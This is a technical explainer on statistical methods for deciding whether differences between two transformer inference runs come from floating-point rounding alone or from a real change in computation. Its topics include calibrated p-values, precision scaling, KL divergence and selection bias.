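Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a new version of an inference program still computes the same function as the old one. The two versions should agree in exact arithmetic, so the null hypothesis is that any difference between them comes from rounding alone.

1. Choose the text, layer, position, statistic and significance threshold before looking at any differences.
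2. Run the old version once as a baseline.
3. Run the old version m more times, changing only the rounding each time, for example through the batch size. The m distances from the baseline are the noise draws.
4. Run the new version and measure its distance from the same baseline.
5. Count the draws that are at least as large as the observed distance. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

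If the versions differ only by rounding, the new pass is another rounding variant, so its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 distances. The chance that k or fewer of the m draws match or exceed it is then (k + 1)/(m + 1), whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

Suppose that m = 99 and the median draw is 0.013.

| Observed difference | Noise ratio | Draws at least as large | p-value |
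|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.9 | 56 | 0.57 |
| 0.029 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 0.052 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same p-value, though one difference is 25 times the other. With m draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a threshold of 0.01 needs at least 99 draws, and a threshold of 0.001 needs 999. With only 19 draws, even a ratio of a million gives p = 0.05. The ratio and the p-value are therefore best reported together.

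A common mistake is to use k/m, which is zero whenever no draw reaches the observed value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives at the usual thresholds. With 20 draws, k/m is zero in 1 of every 21 tests of a true null hypothesis, so the false positive rate is at least 4.8% even with a 1% threshold. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a way to remember the correction, which is to count the observation itself as one of the draws.

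The draws must also be distinct. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes select the same kernels and return the same bits. If 99 batch sizes produce only 12 different hidden states, they count as about 12 draws. Comparing every pair of 15 passes doesn't give 105 independent distances either, because the pairs share passes.

Infinite and NaN values should count as larger than every draw. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) corrupts bits in matrix products and measures how often a test detects the corruption. The study initially scored infinite and NaN values as if they were small, and in one setting detection seemed to fall from 91% to 85% when the number of corrupted bits rose from two to four. With the values scored correctly, detection rose from 96% to 99%.

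### Thresholds beyond the number of draws

Some applications need a false positive rate far too low to measure with a practical number of samples, so their designers have to assume a shape for the noise distribution and extrapolate.

In *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023) tested fMRIPrep, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis. They ran it 30 times with random rounding and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each voxel (a point in the scan). They scored a new result x as z = (x − μ)/σ and converted z to a p-value with the normal distribution. A scan has around a million voxels, so an overall threshold of 0.05 becomes 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each one, or a z of about 5.45.

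Thirty runs are too few to support such a small probability. Even if the noise is exactly normal, μ and σ are only estimates, so the correct distribution is Student's t. It gives a false positive rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per voxel, nearly 200 times the intended rate.

Khosla had much more data but ran into a similar difficulty. Khosla's test computes the sum of each row of a matrix product twice, once from the finished product and once from the two original matrices. The two sums should differ only by rounding. Khosla measured about 80 million error-free row differences in bf16, fitted a standard formula to the largest 1%, and extrapolated to a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶, which one correct product in a million should exceed.

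However, a pilot run of 2,000 correct products had produced a difference of 3.25 × 10⁻⁶. If the false positive rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing a difference that large in 2,000 products would be 0.2%. The threshold's closeness to the observed maximum therefore suggests that the true rate is higher than stated, although Khosla treats it as reassuring.

The largest observed value isn't a stable threshold because it tends to grow with the sample size. Khosla's maximum was 2.68 × 10⁻⁶ in a run of 500 products. Using the largest of m draws as the cut-off gives a false positive rate of about 1/(m + 1).

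### What do ratios of 1, 10 and 1,000 mean?

The same ratio corresponds to a much larger change in bf16 than in fp32. The table uses an assumed typical noise level of 0.01 in bf16 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in fp32.

| Noise ratio | Relative difference in bf16 | Relative difference in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0000005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0005 |

A ratio **near 1** means the difference is about as large as rounding would produce. By definition, half of the noise draws have a ratio of at least 1. Ratios of 2 or 3 also occur among Khatri's rounding-only differences. The ratio can also rise slightly if the tested passes share less rounding error than the passes used to set the noise floor.

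A difference about 10 times the noise floor is usually too large to be rounding noise at that position, but the floor itself may be wrong. Comparing two bf16 passes against a floor measured in fp16 gives a ratio of about 8 from rounding alone. A floor taken from texts less sensitive to rounding than the one under test can have a similar effect. If the floor comes from the same text and format, the difference probably has a cause other than rounding.

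In fp32, a ratio near 1,000 is far beyond ordinary rounding but still a small change. It corresponds to a relative difference of 0.0005, about a third of what changing the batch size causes in fp16, and in Khatri's data that larger change altered the first generated token for only 0.4% of texts. In bf16, a ratio of 1,000 would make the difference ten times as long as the hidden state. Two unrelated vectors of equal length have a relative difference of only about 1.4, so such a ratio points to a bug, a change of scale or a hidden state with an unusually small norm.

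In Khatri's data, rounding noise after the third layer was around 0.003, while hidden states from passes processing different tokens differed by about 1, roughly 300 times as much.

### Why not use a library's default tolerance?

Programmers often compare arrays with a function called allclose. In NumPy and PyTorch, its default settings accept two arrays if every pair of entries satisfies

|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|.

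Two different bf16 numbers of ordinary size are at least 0.39% apart, so this rule accepts bf16 hidden states only if they are practically identical. It would reject nearly all the pairs in Khatri's bf16 data that differ only by rounding.

In fp32, the same rule can be far too lenient. If every entry changes by one part in 100,000, the arrays pass, although the relative difference is about 20 times the noise floor Khatri measured for Gemma. The rule can also reject fp32 passes that differ only by rounding, because of their small entries. An entry of 0.001 in a vector whose other entries are around 1 may have an absolute error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 25 times what the rule allows.

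A tolerance suited to the format can still miss real faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026), which is unrelated to noisefloat, tested a set of checks for models that multiply 8-bit integers. The integer sums are exact, so correct kernels can differ only in the last stage, which rescales each sum and rounds it to bf16. Chen introduced five faults into this stage and tested them on inputs recorded from 196 layers of a small Qwen model. Four of the five faults passed every check in all 4,704 trials.

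The tolerance was one bf16 step, the smallest that allows for legitimate rounding differences. But each of the five faults also moves an output by at most one step, so the test misses them. A looser tolerance would miss them too, and a tighter one would reject correct kernels. Chen removed the legitimate differences by making every scale factor a power of two. The order of the rescaling steps then no longer affects the result, so correct kernels must match exactly. With these scale factors, two widely used kernels agreed in all 196 layers, compared with 8 layers under the ordinary scale factors.

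A statistic that combines many entries can also reveal a fault that no single entry reveals. One of Chen's faults rounds every output towards zero instead of to the nearest number, which shifts entries towards zero by half a step on average. Legitimate rounding differences are typically at most about 0.4 steps and go in both directions, so they would nearly cancel when averaged over 4,096 independent entries, leaving about 0.006 steps. The fault's average shift would be almost 80 times as large.

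### Finding a small effect below the noise

A real computation can be too small to change the noise ratio noticeably. Suppose it adds a vector with relative length ε to the hidden state, and rounding adds independent noise with relative length η. The expected relative difference is about

√(ε² + η²).

If ε is a tenth of η, the total is only 0.5% larger than the noise alone. A non-significant result at one position is therefore weak evidence that the passes compute the same thing.

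Flipping one of the three lowest bits in a bf16 entry changes it by 0.4% to 3%. In Khosla's experiment, the test detected none of 600 such corruptions, including those with two or four flipped bits, because the changes were too small to stand out in the sum of a 4,096-entry row. It detected 76% of single flips in the exponent bits, which cause much larger changes.

If an effect points in the same direction in many texts, the experimenter can divide each difference vector h′ − h by the length of h and average the results. Averaging over N texts shrinks independent noise by a factor of √N and leaves the effect's length unchanged. Averaging the lengths of the vectors instead would not cancel the noise, because lengths are never negative.

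**Projection.** The experimenter can also measure the difference along one direction v, a vector of length 1 fixed in advance:

(h′ − h) · v / ‖h‖.

Projecting onto v keeps the full length of an effect that points along v, but only about 1/64 of the length of noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The next table gives an example in which the effect is a tenth as long as the noise.

| Measurement | Effect divided by noise |
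|---|---|
| Length of one difference | 0.1 |
| Length of the average difference over 100 texts | 1 |
| Projection of one difference | 6.4 |
| Average projection over 100 texts | 64 |

These are best-case figures. If only a fifth of the effect lies along v, the last two fall to 1.3 and 13. Khatri found more noise along the directions in which hidden states vary most, so a direction that separates two kinds of text may well be one of the noisier ones.

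The calibrated test still works for these statistics if each noise draw is calculated the same way as the statistic being tested. For an average projection over 100 texts, one draw is the average projection over the same 100 texts in a rounding-only comparison. This also accounts for rounding errors that don't average out because they are consistent across texts. The projection direction has to come from other data, for example from a classifier trained on separate texts.

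*DiFR* uses a random projection to reduce the amount of data sent to a verifier. It multiplies hidden states by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to between 2 and 32. On average this shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor, so the noise ratio stays about the same. But each measurement becomes less precise. With 32 numbers, the squared length of a difference has a random error of about 25%.

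Averaging can hide an effect that is confined to a few entries. An earlier version of Khosla's test summed all the rows into one total and detected none of 1,800 corruptions of the sign or mantissa bits. Comparing each row separately detected 155 of 200 single sign flips. Averaging over texts is appropriate for an effect that recurs across them, but a large change in one coordinate calls for a statistic that examines coordinates separately.

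### Large ratios without a new computation

A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. Suppose a hidden state has length 200 and a rounding error of length 0.8, so the relative error is 0.4%. If the next layer cancels most of the state and leaves a length of 10, the same error becomes 8%. Against a noise floor of 1% pooled from other positions, the ratio is 8. Noise samples from the same position would also differ by around 8%, so the ratio would be close to 1.

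Khosla first used the signed sum of all entries in the product as the denominator, which comes close to zero when positive and negative entries cancel. This created extreme ratios. The largest was 389 times the median, and the ratios correlated strongly (0.79) with the reciprocal of their denominators. Khosla then switched to a sum of absolute values, which varied by only about 0.1% between products.

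The ratio for a single small coordinate can also be enormous through rounding alone. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) generated text with Llama-3.1-8B in bf16, then recomputed the final hidden states in one prefill pass. They compared the coordinates' exponents between the two passes for 2,000 prompts. The exponents matched in 99.5% of cases among the 128 largest coordinates, but in only 91.5% among all 4,096. In about 16,000 cases the exponents differed by 100 or more, which Ong and colleagues attribute to cancellation that leaves an exact zero in one pass. Only six of these cases were among the larger half of the coordinates.

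The other cause of a large ratio is unusual sensitivity to rounding. In Islam and colleagues' experiments, the largest shift that tiny perturbations caused in Llama's final hidden state was about 146 times as large on one dataset as on the other. An experimenter who measured the rounding floor on the less sensitive dataset and tested a text from the other could get a ratio of that size without any new computation. Chatelain and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain scans, where the number of reliable bits often differed between people by a factor of up to three.

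Measuring the floor on the same text, layer and position guards against both causes. If that takes too much compute, the experimenter should at least report ‖h′ − h‖ and ‖h‖ separately and check whether the highest ratios occur where ‖h‖ is smallest.

### Checking that a provider ran the promised model

Calibrated tolerances are useful for inference verification. A company that runs an open model for customers could save money by using a smaller model or a less precise number format. A verifier can rerun some requests on a trusted copy of the original model and test whether rounding alone could explain the differences.

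For every 32 generated tokens, Ong and colleagues' method stores the 128 largest coordinates of one final hidden state in compressed form. The verifier recomputes them and counts the coordinates whose exponents disagree. For the rest, it calculates the mean and median number of steps between the mantissas. In bf16, a result fails if more than 38 exponents disagree, the mean exceeds 10, or the median exceeds 8.

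| Comparison in bf16 | Exponents that disagree, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model, different attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Threshold | 38 |
| Same model, altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining the same error statistics, so honest runs were bound to pass. Even on fresh data, no errors in 400 prompts would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.7%. They also report only a small margin between bf16 and 8-bit floating point, and suggest that the method may separate the two reliably only when the hardware and attention kernel match.

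*DiFR* calibrates its test on one half of the data and evaluates it on the other. Its null hypothesis is that the provider and verifier differ only by benign numerical noise. In the version that uses only generated tokens, both sides use the same random seed, so they should usually choose the same token. The score is zero when they do, and otherwise the gap between the verifier's preferred token and the provider's token. More than 98% of tokens match in an honest run, so a single token provides little evidence, and the verifier averages the scores over many tokens.

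The results below are for detection at a false positive rate of no more than 1%.

| Change by the provider | Generated tokens needed | Tokens needed when comparing hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 to 20 for Qwen3-30B |

Hidden states are so much more informative because they differ even when the chosen token is the same.

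The choice of what counts as acceptable noise strongly affects what the test can detect. When *DiFR* pooled honest runs of Qwen3-30B from different GPUs, the noise distribution became so wide that the token test could no longer detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, as it could on matching hardware. Detecting the 8-bit cache by comparing hidden states required 7.25 bytes of data per token across two GPU types, against 0.28 on matching GPUs. One honest implementation, from Hugging Face, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so *DiFR* left it out of the main noise distribution. Whether a user should accept a difference of that size is a matter of judgement.

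Yao and colleagues set thresholds for each operation from its error profile. They take the largest error at each percentile over 50 inputs and multiply it by three as a safety margin. None of 1,000 honest runs exceeded the thresholds, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the false positive rate. Because of this margin, an error up to three times as large as any in the calibration data can pass.

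*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) compares distributions instead of individual results. A full-precision reference model processes the same tokens as the provider's model, and the verifier collects the distances between the two models' next-token scores over many requests. A substituted model should make the distances larger overall, while a less precise format should spread them more widely.

They also calculate how many requests a verifier needs to check. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, the test catches only 1% of the altered responses, and it never flags an honest one. The chance of catching the provider on any one request is 0.001, so the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

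N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

This works only if the false positive rate is extremely low. If the test flagged one honest response in 1,000, it would also have a 95% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once in 3,000 requests. To keep that chance below 1%, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 300,000, and confirming that rate by direct sampling would take around 900,000 honest responses with no flags.

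## What happens to the difference when the passes are run at higher precision?

Changing the number format changes the rounding error but not the function that a network computes in exact arithmetic, so an experimenter can run the same two passes in bf16, fp16 and fp32 and compare the differences. If only rounding separates the passes, the difference should shrink roughly in proportion to the unit roundoff u, by a factor of 8 from bf16 to fp16 and 65,536 from bf16 to fp32. If the passes compute different things, the difference levels off above zero as precision increases.

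Running the passes at higher precision can reveal effects too small to detect in bf16. A computation that changes the hidden state by 0.1% cannot be distinguished from typical bf16 noise of 1%. In fp32, where rounding noise may be around 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same change is about 2,000 times larger than the noise.

### Separating the real part from the rounding part

A simple model of the relative difference d is

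d(u) = r + cu,

where r is the real part and c is a constant for the model and the pair of passes. Two formats are enough to solve for both unknowns. Since u is eight times larger in bf16 than in fp16,

r = (8 × d_fp16 − d_bf16) / 7.

The fp32 measurement then provides a check, because cu is nearly zero in fp32, so d should be close to r. The measurements in this table are invented.

| Case | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 | c | r from bf16 and fp16 |
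|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 0.0121 | 0.0016 | 0.0000005 | 3.1 | 0.0001 |
| Real difference | 0.0160 | 0.0055 | 0.0040 | 3.1 | 0.0040 |

In bf16 the two cases look much alike, and a noise ratio would hardly distinguish them. In fp32 they differ by a factor of 8,000. In the first row, the 16-bit measurements alone can't rule out that real computation contributes as much as 0.0001 to the difference, while the fp32 measurement limits that contribution to about 0.0000005.

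Adding the real part and the rounding error is a simplification, because they usually combine more like √(r² + (cu)²). If r is 0.004 and rounding contributes 0.012 in bf16, the measured differences would be 0.0126 in bf16 and 0.0043 in fp16. The additive formula would then put r at 0.0031, about a quarter too low. The fp32 measurement gives 0.004 under either model, which is the best reason to include it.

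Individual rounding differences vary widely, so the experimenter should also compare medians over many texts. For example, if a position differs by 1u in bf16 and 8u in fp16, the difference does not shrink, because u is eight times smaller in fp16. Scatter of this size hardly matters between bf16 and fp32, because fp32's u is 65,536 times smaller than bf16's.

### How closely does measured noise follow the prediction?

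The agreement is good between the 16-bit formats. The hidden-state noise Khatri measured fell almost eightfold. *Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, reports a similar result for a model's outputs. While training Qwen3-4B, the system used one program to generate text and another to recompute the log-probability of each token. The two programs' log-probabilities differed by 0.0122 in bf16 and 0.0016 in fp16, a 7.7-fold reduction.

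The noise falls less regularly when the passes are run in fp32. In Khatri's data, summation error limited the drop for Gemma to a factor of about 10,000, while the noise for Llama and Qwen fell to exactly zero at the end of the prompt. Neither result suggests a real difference between the passes, but an fp32 difference has to be compared with a noise floor measured in fp32, not one scaled down from bf16. The chaotic regime that Islam and colleagues found moves to smaller perturbations as precision rises, so it doesn't undermine the test.

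The precision test can also correct a false positive from the noise ratio. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) used gradients to predict how much a model's outputs change when its weights are stored in fewer bits. A backward pass through the layers computes these gradients, which measure how sensitive a text's log-probability is to each weight. The bf16 and fp32 predictions agreed closely for most texts, but in one set of 512 texts, three or four of the bf16 predictions were more than 10 times too large, and the worst was over 1,000 times too large.

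Rounding was the cause in these cases, although a noise floor measured on the other texts would have ruled it out. When Lu and Ni ran the lower half of the backward pass in fp32 and left the rest in bf16, the error at the bottom of the network typically fell to 1.7% of its previous size. With only the upper half in fp32, 96% of the error remained. Raising the precision of one part at a time can therefore show where an unusual rounding error arises.

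### Why KL divergence shrinks faster

Many studies compare next-token probabilities instead of hidden states, often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the two passes give token k the probabilities pₖ and qₖ, the divergence is

KL = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change. Let zₖ be the first pass's score for token k, and zₖ + δₖ the second pass's score. *SoftWater* (2026), a paper on storing output weights in fewer bits, rewrites the divergence as

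KL = log Σ exp(zₖ + δₖ) − log Σ exp(zₖ) − Σ pₖδₖ.

When every δₖ is zero, the divergence is zero. Its slope with respect to δₖ is qₖ − pₖ, which is also zero there. The first term that remains is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ [Σ pₖδₖ² − (Σ pₖδₖ)²].

This is half the probability-weighted variance of the score changes. It is zero when every score changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change leaves the probabilities the same.

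For example, if two tokens are equally likely and one score rises by 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.00125. If the score rises by an eighth as much, the divergence is about 0.0000195, which is 64 times smaller. If the difference is rounding noise, the divergence should therefore scale with the square of the ratio of u.

| Quantity | bf16 to fp16 | fp16 to fp32 | bf16 to fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
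| Relative difference of hidden states, change in logit margin | 8 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| KL divergence | 64 | about 67 million | about 4.3 billion |

A drop of many millions in KL divergence is therefore what ordinary rounding predicts, and it doesn't mean that fp32 removed some additional effect.

Such small divergences are hard to calculate accurately because the terms of the sum are much larger than the result and nearly cancel. If the scores change by around 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence is around 10⁻¹², far below the error that fp32 log-probabilities introduce into the sum. Converting the scores to fp64 before calculating the divergence reduces this error. This error may be why the divergence fell only four to five million-fold when Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, repeated a study of cached decoding in fp32.

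The scores can also be too coarse. In the bf16 models that Felicio (2026) examined in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, neighbouring values were 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and the two highest scores were exactly equal at a median of 1.16% of steps. Felicio recalculated the scores with the final projection in fp32 for every analysis that depended on margins.

The quadratic rule holds only for small changes. Felicio added random noise to model weights and found that the rule works up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats per token. Lu and Ni tested the rule by moving a model's weights part of the way towards their compressed values. In Qwen3-8B, going from an eighth of the way to the whole way increased the KL divergence by a factor within 5% of the 64 that the rule predicts. In OLMo-2-7B with 4-bit weights, the increase was about 82-fold for typical texts, even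 though its divergence after full compression was smaller than Qwen's, so a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee that the rule applies.

Rounding usually causes much smaller changes than compression does. Lu and Ni also compared bf16 runs of Qwen3-8B that added numbers in different orders, and measured a difference of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text, or less than 0.001 per token. For models without experts, the quadratic rule should be accurate for differences this small. It predicts about 0.003 nats per text for the same comparison in fp16.

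### A wide gap between rounding and real differences

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, had to decide whether a quantity derived from an attention matrix A was exactly zero or merely small. Each row of A holds the weights that one token gives to all the others, and these add up to one. The matrix's Dobrushin coefficient, κ(A), is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of its two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 when all the rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows have no overlap.

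Earlier researchers had modelled the residual connection by averaging A with the identity matrix I, and had shown that

κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)).

Rola proved when the two sides are equal. Among the pairs of tokens whose rows differ the most, at least one must be a pair in which each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. The rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) meet this condition, and both sides are 0.75. Swapping the rows makes each token attend more to the other one, which lowers the left side to 0.25 and leaves a gap of 0.5 between the sides.

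For random matrices that met the condition, the gap should have been zero, but in fp32 it came out as large as 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is about the size of the smallest real gaps in trained models, so rounding error and real gaps could not be separated. Rola therefore converted each matrix to fp64, which changes none of its values, and calculated the gap there. The gaps that should have been zero were now below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The largest had shrunk by a factor of at least 400 million, close to the 537 million expected from the ratio of the unit roundoffs.

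Rola calculated 562,752 gaps for attention matrices from trained image and language models, after averaging over attention heads. All but one were either below 10⁻¹⁴ or at least 10⁻⁷, and the exception was 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rola counted gaps below 10⁻¹⁰ as zero, but any threshold between 10⁻¹⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁸ would have given the same counts. The separation was less clear for individual attention heads, where the choice of threshold could change the share of zero gaps by up to 1.6 percentage points.

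As a further check, Rola tested the condition directly on the attention weights. For two of the image models, the result matched the one from the gap in all 6,144 cases each, including 2,190 in which the condition failed.

This example is unusually easy to interpret because only the final calculation changed precision, whereas rerunning a whole transformer at higher precision can change several other things too. The models still computed attention in fp32, with the same weights, kernels and hardware, so the matrices still contain the models' rounding errors.

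### What can make the test misleading?

Every run needs to use the same rounded weights, because rounding fp32 weights to bf16 slightly changes the function the model computes. If one pass uses the original weights and the other uses the rounded ones, the resulting difference remains at any precision, so it looks like real computation rather than rounding noise.

The solution is to round the weights to bf16 once and convert those values to the other formats. Conversion to fp32 is exact. Conversion to fp16 is exact for weights between about 0.0000076 and 65,504 in size, but smaller ones can lose digits. LayerCast, a modification of vLLM by Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in bf16 and converts each to fp32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than ordinary fp32, which takes about twice the memory and time of bf16.

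A run labelled fp32 may also do part of its arithmetic at lower precision. If the GPU uses TF32, a pair that differs only in rounding might show differences of 0.0121 in bf16, 0.0016 in fp16 and 0.0010 in nominal fp32. The two 16-bit values imply a real part r of only 0.0001, so the larger fp32 value, which could be mistaken for a real part, is a warning sign of reduced precision. Fused kernels can cause similar trouble. Jiang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, contains optimisations that require low-precision formats, so a program cannot simply switch it to fp32.

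The best way to check that every operation runs at the higher precision is to include a pair of passes that would be equal in exact arithmetic but use different reduction orders. The difference between their hidden states should fall to around 10⁻⁶ in fp32. If it stays near 0.001, some operation is still running at lower precision.

Raising the precision of only part of the network doesn't always bring two passes closer together. Du and colleagues tried to make bf16 and fp16 runs of TinyLlama generate the same text. When they recalculated the final projection in fp32 wherever the two highest scores were nearly tied, 63% of the outputs matched exactly. When they also recalculated the transformer layers, only 44% matched. The predicted factors of 8 and 65,536 apply when the whole network changes format.

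Large models may need different hardware in fp32, as Khatri's two larger ones did. Lu and Ni spread a 32-billion-parameter model over three GPUs. Changing the hardware is acceptable as long as both passes of each pair use the same set-up. The change may then affect c, but not r.

The difference no longer shrinks in proportion to the rounding error once rounding has changed a generated token or the choice of expert. Two passes that process different tokens have very different hidden states in any floating-point format. The difference then disappears abruptly at the precision where both passes choose the same token. For generated text, the experimenter can avoid this by feeding the same tokens to both passes.

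Expert choices are harder to control because they occur inside the network. Lu and Ni compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to 8 bits. When they reduced the resulting change in its weights to a quarter, the KL divergence fell by a factor of about 2.4 instead of the expected 16, and the share of expert choices that changed fell from 11.7% to 6.6%. They present this as an observation because their control experiment on a model without experts had failed. But the uncompressed model's fp32 and bf16 runs also disagreed on 12% of expert choices, so a precision test on a mixture-of-experts model should record the choices or force them to match.

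A difference that vanishes in fp32 may come from a bug that affects only the low-precision code. Gemma's overflow in fp16 is a similar case. A faulty bf16 attention kernel would also look like a rounding problem if switching to fp32 selected a different kernel. The experimenter can check by running the fp32 kernel's algorithm in bf16. If the difference disappears there too, the original kernel caused it.

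## What goes wrong when positions are chosen because their differences are large?

The p-value for a single position is valid only if the experimenter picked that position before seeing its difference. People often compute the differences at every position, then study the positions where they are large. Rounding noise varies, so some positions have large differences by chance, and selecting the largest differences picks out these positions. They then appear to exceed the noise even if the passes differ only by rounding.

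### A finding made of pure noise

Suppose an experimenter runs a 2,048-token text through a 32-layer model twice, in two ways that would give equal hidden states in exact arithmetic. If each combination of position and layer is called a cell, there are 65,536 cells to compare.

1. Calculate the noise ratio in every cell.
2. Keep the cells with the largest ratios.
3. Report that the ratios in these cells are far above 1.

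To estimate the size of the false effect, suppose the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, independently in each cell. About two-thirds of the ratios then lie between 0.56 and 1.8. This spread is realistic because the rounding-only differences Khatri measured after the third layer in bf16 ranged over a factor of about 30, which is six of these standard deviations.

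| Cells kept | Number of cells | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65,536 | 1.0 |
| The top 1% | 655 | 4.6 |
| The largest | 1 | 12 |

A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.17 standard deviations with a probability of 1 in 65,536, so on average one of 65,536 cells does. The largest value averages about 4.30 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a ratio of 10^(0.25 × 4.30) = 11.9. The top 1% begins at 2.33 standard deviations, a ratio of 3.8, and averages 2.67, a ratio of 4.6. The 4.6 is the geometric mean of the ratios in the top 1%, and their ordinary average is 4.7.

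A ratio of 10 would be strong evidence at a position chosen in advance, but here about two cells exceed it by chance. A significance test on the selected cells is even more misleading. All 655 cells in the top 1% have ratios above 1, so an experimenter who treats each as a coin toss gets a p-value of 2⁻⁶⁵⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁹⁷, from data that contain only rounding error.

Heavier tails hardly change the top 1% but greatly change the maximum. The next table uses Student's t distributions with the same standard deviation in place of the normal distribution.

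| Distribution of the logarithm | Ratio at which the top 1% begins | Ratio that one cell in 65,536 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.8 | 11 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 4.2 | 40 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 4.5 | 580 |

The first two rows would look almost the same in a histogram of a few hundred noise ratios, so an experimenter can't find a safe cut-off for the maximum by fitting a curve to ordinary positions.

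Dependence between cells, by contrast, lowers the expected largest ratio. If all 32 layers at a position had the same ratio, there would be only 2,048 independent values, and the largest would average about 7 instead of 12. Real layers fall between full independence and identical ratios because the residual stream carries earlier errors forward.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier. A functional MRI scan measures activity in tens of thousands of voxels, and researchers usually analyse only some of them closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) gave the name "double dipping" to selecting voxels and then analysing them with the same data. Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis.

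They demonstrated the effect on real scans. Volunteers had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels from the training half only, accuracy for the task fell to chance, which showed that the original task result was false. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

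Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, studied correlations between brain activity and personality. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and kept the voxels that correlated with a random "personality" score at p < 0.01. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so the average activity of the selected voxels correlated very strongly with the score even though the two were unrelated. Of the 53 papers in their survey, 28 had selected voxels this way.

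Their example from outside neuroscience is a weather station in Alaska whose temperature readings correlated at −0.87 with a set of shares over ten trading days. They got this figure by comparing the readings with 3,315 New York securities and averaging the strongest correlations.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the paper's argument overstated and pointed to the familiar need to account for multiple tests. Correcting for multiple tests can establish that an effect exists, but it doesn't make the estimated size of the effect correct. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this by simulating a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, but not to D. They located the region by the difference between A and D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. In the selected voxels, a test at the 5%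 significance level then found a difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, although there was none.

Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated, but argued that the main cause was small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. If only estimates above a threshold count as findings, those that pass tend to be too large even when the effect is real, a bias known as the winner's curse.

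The winner's curse also applies to hidden states. Suppose a real computation doubles the difference at a position, so that its true ratio is 2, and the noise has the same spread as before. The measured ratio exceeds a threshold of 3.8 in 13% of experiments, and in those it is typically 5.1. It exceeds a threshold of 10 in only 0.26% of experiments, where it is typically 12. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false positives but further exaggerates the real effects that pass it.

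### Why rerunning the selected positions proves nothing

In neuroscience, scanning the same people again gives new noise, so a false effect usually disappears in the second scan and replication is a good defence. An exact rerun of a transformer repeats its rounding errors, so the cell with a ratio of 12 has the same ratio every time, and an experimenter could easily report this as a perfect replication.

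*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a guide to neural network design, explains that people nevertheless treat rounding error as random because where the exact value falls between two floating-point numbers is effectively arbitrary. Getting a new sample of the error therefore requires changing the intermediate values, for example by using a different batch size. This worked for Khatri even with PyTorch's deterministic mode on.

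The difference between two passes contains the rounding errors of both. If a position stood out because the baseline pass had an unusually large error there, it will stand out again in every comparison with that baseline. Redrawing only the other pass is therefore not enough if the noise floor was measured from a different baseline. The experimenter should redraw both passes, or at least measure the noise draws from the same baseline.

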